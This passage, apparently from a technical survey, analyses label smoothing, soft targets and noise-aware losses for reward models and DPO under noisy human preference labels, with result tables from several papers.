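|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Llama-2-13B-chat | 22.20 | 18.34 | 24.32 |
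| Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 | 45.78 | 39.16 | 51.20 |

These numbers are improvements, not win rates, and the paper doesn't give the starting model's win rate beside them. If they are relative improvements and the starting Llama model won 40% of its comparisons, DPO would have won 58.3%, cDPO 55.7% and rDPO 60.5%. The gap between cDPO and DPO would then be 2.6 points instead of the 6.6 the table seems to show. The table has no error bars, but the three methods rank in the same order for both models.

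Chowdhury and colleagues tuned ε only for rDPO, which favored it over cDPO. They tried values from 0.1 to 0.4, picked 0.1 because it gave the best accuracy on part of the test set, and then used 0.1 for cDPO as well. Since plain DPO is cDPO with ε at 0, the result shows that 0.1 was worse than no smoothing in these runs, but it leaves open whether 0.01 or 0.05 would also have been worse.

Both judges are language models, which may favor longer answers regardless of quality. If smoothing changes the length of the answers, that could explain some of the gap. The robot and film-review experiments don't have this problem because their true reward is known.

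Other robust methods are also hard to tune. Nishimori and colleagues point out that earlier ones need either a known noise rate or extra hyperparameters.

### Smoothing in a generative reward model

In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) make the most favorable claim about smoothing, calling it critical for their reward model. GRAM is a language model that reads the prompt and both responses, then predicts the token "A" if the first response is better or "B" if the second is. It first learns to write both responses from the prompt, without preference labels, and then learns to predict the labels.

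GRAM's smoothed loss has the same formula as the one for ordinary reward models, the plain loss plus ε times the margin. But GRAM's margin is the difference between the network's raw outputs for "A" and "B" when given both responses together. An ordinary reward model scores each response separately, so its margins must add up. If it scores response X 2 points above Y and Y 2 points above Z, then X is 4 points above Z. GRAM's margins don't have to add up, so it can reach the target margin on all three pairs at once.

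They trained on up to 400,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection, with ε at 0.1 and no added label flips. The table combines their results for a model with 3 billion parameters. The first test uses 1,000 pairs from the same collection, and the second is RewardBench, which has about 3,000 pairs from other sources.

| First training stage | Smoothing | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
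| No | None | 65.3% | 78.8% |
| No | "Vanilla" | 66.2% | 79.0% |
| No | Between A and B | 66.7% | 80.2% |
| Yes | None | 68.4% | 82.1% |
| Yes | "Vanilla" | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Yes | Between A and B | 70.6% | 83.6% |

Smoothing between the two labels raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.2 points. The gains are consistent but modest, and calling smoothing "critical" seems too strong. The first training stage alone, without smoothing, added 3.1 points on one test and 3.3 on the other. A gain of 2.2 points on 1,000 pairs is 22 more correct answers, and the results don't show how much accuracy varies between training runs.

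The "vanilla" version presumably spreads ε over the model's whole vocabulary, as in ordinary language-model training. With about 128,000 tokens, the wrong label would get a target probability of less than one in a million, and the target margin between "A" and "B" would be about 14 instead of 2.20. This version would therefore hardly limit the margin, which is consistent with its smaller gains.

Wang, Gan and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, but the smoothed baseline there appears to be the vanilla version, so the comparison probably didn't test the smoothed Bradley-Terry loss. GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those of a reference system 6.75% of the time without smoothing and 8.82% with it. After a correction for length, the rates were 5.80% and 7.94%. They standardised the rewards to a common mean and variance during PPO, which largely removes the effect of score size on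 the KL penalty and makes this the fairest of the PPO comparisons in that respect.

They also varied ε in a model with 8 billion parameters. Accuracy peaked at 71.9% on Unified-Feedback with ε around 0.01, and at 85.1% on RewardBench with ε at 0.1. Larger values lowered accuracy on both tests. They chose 0.1 based on these results, so the RewardBench scores they report for GRAM are somewhat optimistic.

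Wang, Gan and colleagues didn't smooth the ordinary reward models they used for comparison. Duan and colleagues smoothed theirs, which usually raised accuracy on RewardBench.

### Explanations for the mixed results

Smoothing may help reward models more than it helps DPO. The gains in GRAM, most of Duan and colleagues' comparisons and the PPO result on film reviews fit this pattern, as do cDPO's worse results on film reviews and HH. But only the film-review experiment compared the two methods on the same data, and its flip rate was very high.

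The flip rate could also affect the results. Flipped labels already smooth the plain loss, so in theory the best smoothing value falls as the flip rate rises. GRAM's gains without added flips and cDPO's poor score with 40% flips are consistent with this, but the PPO result at the same flip rate is not. A proper test requires several smoothing values at each flip rate. Lukasik and colleagues and Wei and colleagues ran such tests with image classifiers, but none of the preference experiments above included one.

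Smoothing helps image classifiers partly by reducing memorisation, but this is less likely to explain the benefit for GRAM, which was trained on each preference label only once. Smoothing might help more with longer training. To test this, researchers would have to train with and without smoothing for different numbers of epochs and check the predictions on pairs whose labels they had flipped.

The effect of β would be easiest to test. In the film-review task, if cDPO used an ε of 0.4, its best margin was about a fifth of plain DPO's. Dividing cDPO's β by five would therefore give both losses about the same target for the policy's log-ratios. If cDPO then matched DPO's score of 0.88, the original gap would have come from the strength of the KL penalty rather than from how smoothing handles wrong labels.

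## Choosing the smoothing value and setting it pair by pair

Developers usually choose the smoothing value by rule of thumb, as Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024) point out in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*. Annotator agreement is a natural starting point, but it suggests two different values. The contractors who labeled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which gives a value of 0.27 if developers use the disagreement rate, or 0.16 if they use the flip rate calculated by assuming independent errors.

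Suppose a large network fits every label separately, so that every pair ends at the same target margin. If the reward model should predict what a second annotator would choose, the best ε is the disagreement rate of 0.27, which gives a target margin of 0.99. If it should predict the true label, assuming each pair has one, the best ε is the flip rate of 0.16, which gives a target margin of 1.65.

Both values are too high for a network that learns mostly from what similar pairs have in common, because conflicting labels already limit its margins. With unlimited labels for every kind of pair, the best ε for predicting annotators is 0. Real reward models lie between these extremes, so it is better to treat the disagreement rate as a rough upper limit on ε than as a recommended value.

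### Validation with noisy labels

To choose a value below that upper limit, a developer can train with several values of ε and compare the resulting models on held-out pairs. The smoothed loss is unsuitable for this because its minimum rises with ε. The developer can use accuracy or the plain loss instead, but label noise affects the two differently.

If a share η of the validation labels is flipped uniformly at random, a true accuracy a becomes a measured accuracy of η + (1 − 2η) · a. A 20% flip rate shrinks a true lead of 2 points between two smoothing values to 1.2 points. With 1,000 validation pairs, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the better value can easily look worse. A larger validation set makes this less likely.

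The plain validation loss is lowest for the model that best predicts the noisy labels, and more data won't change that. If careful annotators prefer a response 99% of the time and 10% of labels are flipped, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.11 instead of 4.60. Choosing the smoothing value by this loss therefore leads to too much smoothing. Accuracy and loss also both improve when a model learns a bias that the annotators share, such as a liking for links that don't work.

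A small, carefully labeled validation set may be more useful than a large noisy one. Discussing the pairs before labeling them should make the labels more consistent, as it did for Stiennon and colleagues' researchers. Few teams would have time to discuss every training pair, but they could discuss a few hundred validation pairs.

### Vote shares and graded answers

A single ε gives an easy call, such as whether to give out someone's home address, the same target as a near-tie. If several people judged each pair, the target can instead be the share who picked each response. Annotators can also rate how strong their preference is, though developers often discard this information. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that Llama 3's annotators graded their preferences on four levels, but training treated the top two as the same and discarded the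 other two.

They propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. Training uses 0.75 as the target, which gives a best margin of log 3 ≈ 1.10. A tie has a target of 0.5, as it did for Christiano and colleagues. "Better" still has a target of 1 and no finite best margin, which is a reason to smooth that grade.

The method assumes that the targets, averaged over annotators, match the share of the population that prefers each response. If so, graded and yes-or-no labels lead to the same best scores with unlimited data, but graded labels help because they vary less. If 80% of people prefer the Rayleigh answer, a yes-or-no label has a variance of 0.16. If annotators can declare ties, and 60% say "better" and 40% say "the same", the average is still 0.8 but the variance is 0.06. A fixed ε also reduces the variance, but it moves the best margin.

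Liu and colleagues tested this with about 80,000 pairs and two small reward models. They drew labels with two, three or five levels from the preference probabilities of a larger reward model with 27 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over five runs.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
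| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

The gains were at most about half a point on held-out pairs from the training collection. The experiment used no human grading, and the simulated labels satisfied the assumption by construction.

The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offers a rough check against real people. Participants repeated their "slightly better" choices 58.6% of the time, compared with the 62.5% expected from someone who picks a response with probability 0.75 each time. They repeated "much better" choices 73.9% of the time, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.85. The samples were small, but a target of 1 for the top grade looks too high.

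Ties also help control the size of the scores. In a second experiment with 32,768 training pairs, Liu and colleagues replaced a quarter of the clear preferences with ties. The Gemma model's loss, measured against the larger model's probabilities, fell from 6.48 to 0.60. A model that always predicts 50% would have a loss of 0.69, so the version without ties was extremely overconfident even though it ranked 94% of the held-out pairs correctly. Accuracy on those pairs rose by about a point, but RewardBench accuracy did not consistently improve across different shares of ties.

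### Targets from an ensemble

Most datasets have one ungraded label per pair, so a pair-specific target has to come from a model. Wang and colleagues scored the HH training pairs with ten reward models, and about a quarter of the pairs had a negative mean margin. They then sorted the pairs by mean margin and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Reversing the labels in the two tenths with the lowest margins made those pairs useful training data.

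On the tenth of pairs with the highest mean margins, the plain training loss quickly fell to almost zero while the validation loss rose. Soft labels kept the training loss from collapsing and raised validation accuracy. They had almost no effect on the pairs between the 30th and 40th percentiles, where the two responses were nearly tied. Smoothing therefore helped on the pairs whose labels were least in doubt, which suggests that the benefit came from limiting the margins, not from correcting mistakes.

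*Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, the conference version by Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), reports that label smoothing also helped on the lowest tenth, with settings of 0.05 and 0.2, while the setting for the highest tenth was 0.8. These numbers make sense together only if they are the chosen response's target. The "smoothing" on the lowest tenth then reversed the label and softened the result, whereas an ε of 0.05 would only slightly soften the original label.

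Their full method uses the mean margin μ to set every pair's target to σ(μ), so the pair's loss is lowest when its margin is μ. The refusal to give out a singer's address keeps its large margin, and the pair about studying, whose label they consider wrong, gets a negative margin. The final reward model is trained to reproduce the average margins of the ten earlier models. This preserves differences in preference strength that a single ε would erase, but it requires training eleven reward models instead of one.

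They compared these soft targets with two simpler changes. One reverses the labels of the pairs with the lowest mean margins. The other, the adaptive margin, keeps the target at 1 but makes the loss −log σ(Δ − μ), so a pair with a large μ needs a larger margin to reach the same loss. (The printed formula has μ outside the logistic function, where it would have no effect on training.)

With the plain loss, validation accuracy on HH peaked near 4,500 steps and then declined, while the runs with reversed labels or soft targets stayed stable. One pass through the roughly 153,000 training pairs takes about 4,800 steps at the stated batch size, so the decline began around the time training began to repeat the same labels. Stopping after one epoch would probably have avoided most of the decline.

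At its peak, the plain model scored higher on the original validation labels than the models with corrected labels did, so a developer who relied on those labels would have chosen the plain loss. The plain model had no such lead on labels from GPT-4, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it was fitting noise. That is plausible, but the original labels may also contain human preferences that GPT-4 doesn't share. Their third validation set contains only pairs on which GPT-4 and the annotators agreed, so it can't show why the two disagreed on the others.

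Wang and colleagues then trained policies with PPO and no KL penalty. With the plain reward model or the adaptive margin alone, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model rose sharply and erratically late in training. With the three reward models that corrected suspect labels, it rose steadily. Smaller scores can't fully explain the difference, because reversing labels also steadied the policy, even though a reward model trained with 10% of its labels reversed became confident sooner than the plain one.

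The conference version compares the resulting policies with one trained on the plain reward model. The table gives wins and losses, as judged by GPT-4, on 100 prompts per column, and the rest were ties.

| Change to the reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries | Summaries, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed labels | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 | 53–35 |
| Adaptive margin | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 | 49–36 |
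| Both | 59–6 | 28–16 | 67–25 | 52–34 |
| Soft targets | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 | 61–34 |

Correcting labels made the largest difference on harmlessness. On helpfulness, reversing labels alone produced no improvement. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult open-ended questions, the soft-target policy beat the plain one 55.3% of the time, but its answers were also 14% longer, and language-model judges may favor longer answers. None of these comparisons included ordinary smoothing with one ε for all pairs, so they don't show how much the pair-specific targets added.

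### Targets that follow the model

An ensemble fixes its targets before the final training run. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu and colleagues change them during training instead. Every chosen response starts with a target y of 1, and after each epoch the target moves part of the way towards the model's own prediction:

new y = (1 − b) · old y + b · σ(Δ)

Their experiments with language models used an update rate b of 0.7. If the sky pair has a margin of 1 after the first epoch, its new target is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.731 = 0.81, and its best margin becomes 1.46. For the misclick with a margin of −4, the new target is 0.31 and the best margin is −0.79, so the target now favors the response the annotator rejected. After one epoch, this reversal happens to every pair whose chosen response has a predicted probability below 0.29.

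The researchers designed the method for datasets like their three-armed bandit, where one pair has far more comparisons than another. In the continuous approximation, a margin that can move freely settles where

σ(Δ) = s − cΔ

Here s is the share of labels that favor the response, and c is how fast the targets move relative to the margin. With one label, s is 1, and the margin settles at 1.63 if c is 0.1 but at 0.40 if c is 1. Many comparisons of the same pair move its margin quickly, which makes c small, so the margin gets close to its correct value before the targets change much. With a single comparison, the target falls towards 0.5 before the margin has moved much.

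Zhu and colleagues derive a different resting point, with a margin of 0 and a target of 0.5, which would mean that long training erases everything the model has learned. Their equations use one number for all of a pair's labels, even contradictory ones, but the algorithm updates each label separately, and this leads to the formula above. Their guarantee for frequently compared pairs covers only a limited training time, during which the targets hardly change.

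In the researchers' reward-model experiments, the prompts came from HH and the labels from the Bradley-Terry probabilities of a 6-billion-parameter reward model. The labels therefore contained Bradley-Terry randomness but no misclicks or human biases. Moving targets prevented the overfitting that the plain loss showed after one or two epochs, and the test loss kept falling. In PPO, the true reward declined after a few thousand steps with the reward model trained on the plain loss but kept growing with the one trained with moving targets. The researchers also restored the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch because they found that poor targets could damage the model.

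### Confidence Aware Label Smoothing

Huang and colleagues derive a best smoothing value for one pair with one label. They look for the ε that brings the pair's gradient closest to the average gradient over all annotators. If a share q of annotators prefers the Rayleigh answer, the best ε under squared distance is

ε = 2q(1 − q)

This is also the probability that two randomly chosen annotators disagree about the pair. If the goal is instead to exactly match the average gradient as often as possible, the best ε is the smaller of q and 1 − q. For a 90% preference, the two values of ε are 0.18 and 0.1. In simulations of logistic regression with known probabilities, the smaller value gave a lower average test loss, but results varied less between runs with the larger one.

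Since nobody knows q for a real pair, their method, Confidence Aware Label Smoothing (CALS), estimates it for groups of pairs. It groups pairs by how confidently the model favors one response, then counts how often the label contradicts the model:

ε = (N · ε₀ + contradictions) / (N + pairs seen)

The starting value ε₀ counts as if it came from N earlier pairs. With ε₀ at 0.1 and N at 100, a group with 270 contradictions among 900 pairs gets an ε of 280/1,000 = 0.28. Training already computes the predictions used for the counts, so the method adds almost no computation.

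CALS makes the model's preference probabilities less extreme than the annotators'. If the model gives a response a probability of 0.75 and a quarter of the labels contradict it, ε is 0.25. The gradient weight, 1 − ε − σ(Δ), is then 0 for labels that agree with the model and 0.5 for labels that contradict it, so the margin shrinks. The table compares the margins that minimise the loss with unlimited labels.

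| True preference | Correct margin | Fixed ε of 0.1 | CALS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 3.90 |

A fixed ε mainly compresses strong preferences. CALS leaves them mostly intact and pushes near-ties closer to zero, which seems a better fit for a dataset that contains both refusals and differences in wording.

DPO training could stall at the start, when every prediction is 0.5 and about half the labels contradict whichever response the model slightly favors. An ε near 0.5 would then leave almost no gradient. Huang and colleagues found that a larger N helped for predictions near 0.5. They chose it to keep the groups updating at similar rates, but it should also prevent stalling.

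They applied CALS to DPO training of models with 7 and 15 billion parameters and report higher win rates than the baseline, with both GPT-4 and a reward model as judges. For the 7-billion-parameter model, CALS also beat the baseline at smoothing settings of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. These settings are presumably targets for the chosen response, so 1.0 would be plain DPO and the other two would be fixed ε values of 0.1 and 0.2. The starting value for CALS made little difference.

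### The chance that a particular label is wrong

The mixture loss discounts a label according to its probability of being correct, which follows from the assumed flip rate by Bayes' rule. Suppose the flip rate is 10% and the model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.2. The label can arise in two ways:

- The annotator preferred the chosen response and the label is correct: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
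- The annotator preferred the other response and the label flipped: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

The probability that the label is correct is therefore 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) ≈ 0.69. It falls below one half only when the model gives the chosen response a probability lower than the flip rate.

The pair's target of 0.69 is above the model's prediction of 0.2, so the label still pushes the margin up, but with a weight of 0.49 instead of the plain loss's 0.8. The target is always above the prediction as long as the flip rate is below one half. A suspicious label therefore loses influence but never pushes the model away from the response that the annotator chose, whereas reversing the label would.

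*RE-PO*, an ICLR 2026 paper, also uses such an estimate. Xu and colleagues propose FA-DPO in *When Human Preferences Flip*. In this method, the flip rate varies from pair to pair, which can change whether a label is judged more likely correct than not. With the model's probability still at 0.2, a flip rate of 2% makes the label 92% likely to be correct, while a flip rate of 30% makes it only 37% likely.

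PLC-DPO, from August 2026, also allows for pairs with no real preference. Suppose that 80% of labels are correct, 10% are flipped and 10% come from pairs where annotators choose at random. For the same prediction of 0.2, these three explanations have weights of 0.16, 0.08 and 0.05, which give probabilities of 55%, 28% and 17%. The distinction matters because the margin should be in the opposite direction for a flipped label but 0 for a pair with no preference. A single label isn't enough to distinguish a true near-tie from a careless answer to a clear question, since both produce roughly random labels.

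### Confirmed mistakes and overruled minorities

All the model-based methods can reinforce the model's errors, because they may discount or reverse correct labels on pairs that the model misranks. Averaging ten models, as Wang and colleagues do, doesn't remove a bias that all ten share. CALS is safer in this respect, because its ε stays below 0.5, so the target never favors the rejected response. In its theoretical version, ε drops to 0 in any group where the model is wrong more than half the time.

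The opposite failure occurs when a network memorises a wrong label. Its prediction then agrees with the label, so Bayes' rule gives a probability near one that the label is correct. A flip rate estimated from the same predictions will fall towards zero. Scoring each pair with a model that did not train on it avoids this. CALS records each prediction before updating on the pair, so it meets this condition in the first epoch but not in later ones.

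Minority preferences are harder to protect. Suppose 20% of annotators prefer terse answers, nobody makes a mistake, and the network can't tell which annotator labeled which pair. With unlimited labels, the methods would settle on these probabilities for the terse answer:

| Method | Probability of the terse answer |
|---|---|
| Vote shares | 20% |
| Fixed ε of 0.1 | 26% |
| CALS | 32% |
| Iterative data smoothing, c = 0.1 | 29% |
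| Soft targets from an accurate ensemble | 20% |
| Bayes' rule with a 10% flip rate | 12.5% |
| Reversing every label with a negative mean margin | 0% |

Smoothing moves every prediction towards 50%, so it gives the minority's choice a higher probability than its share of the labels. Applying Bayes' rule treats some of the minority's labels as mistakes. If the labels split four to one and the assumed flip rate is 20%, it would treat all of the minority's labels as mistakes, and reversing them would make the labels unanimous.

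With only one label per pair, no calculation can distinguish a mistake from a minority view. Asking the same annotator again, without showing the earlier answer, can help, because a misclick is unlikely to happen twice. Repeating every pair would double the cost of labeling, but the mean margins or Bayes' rule can limit the repeats to labels that a method is about to override.
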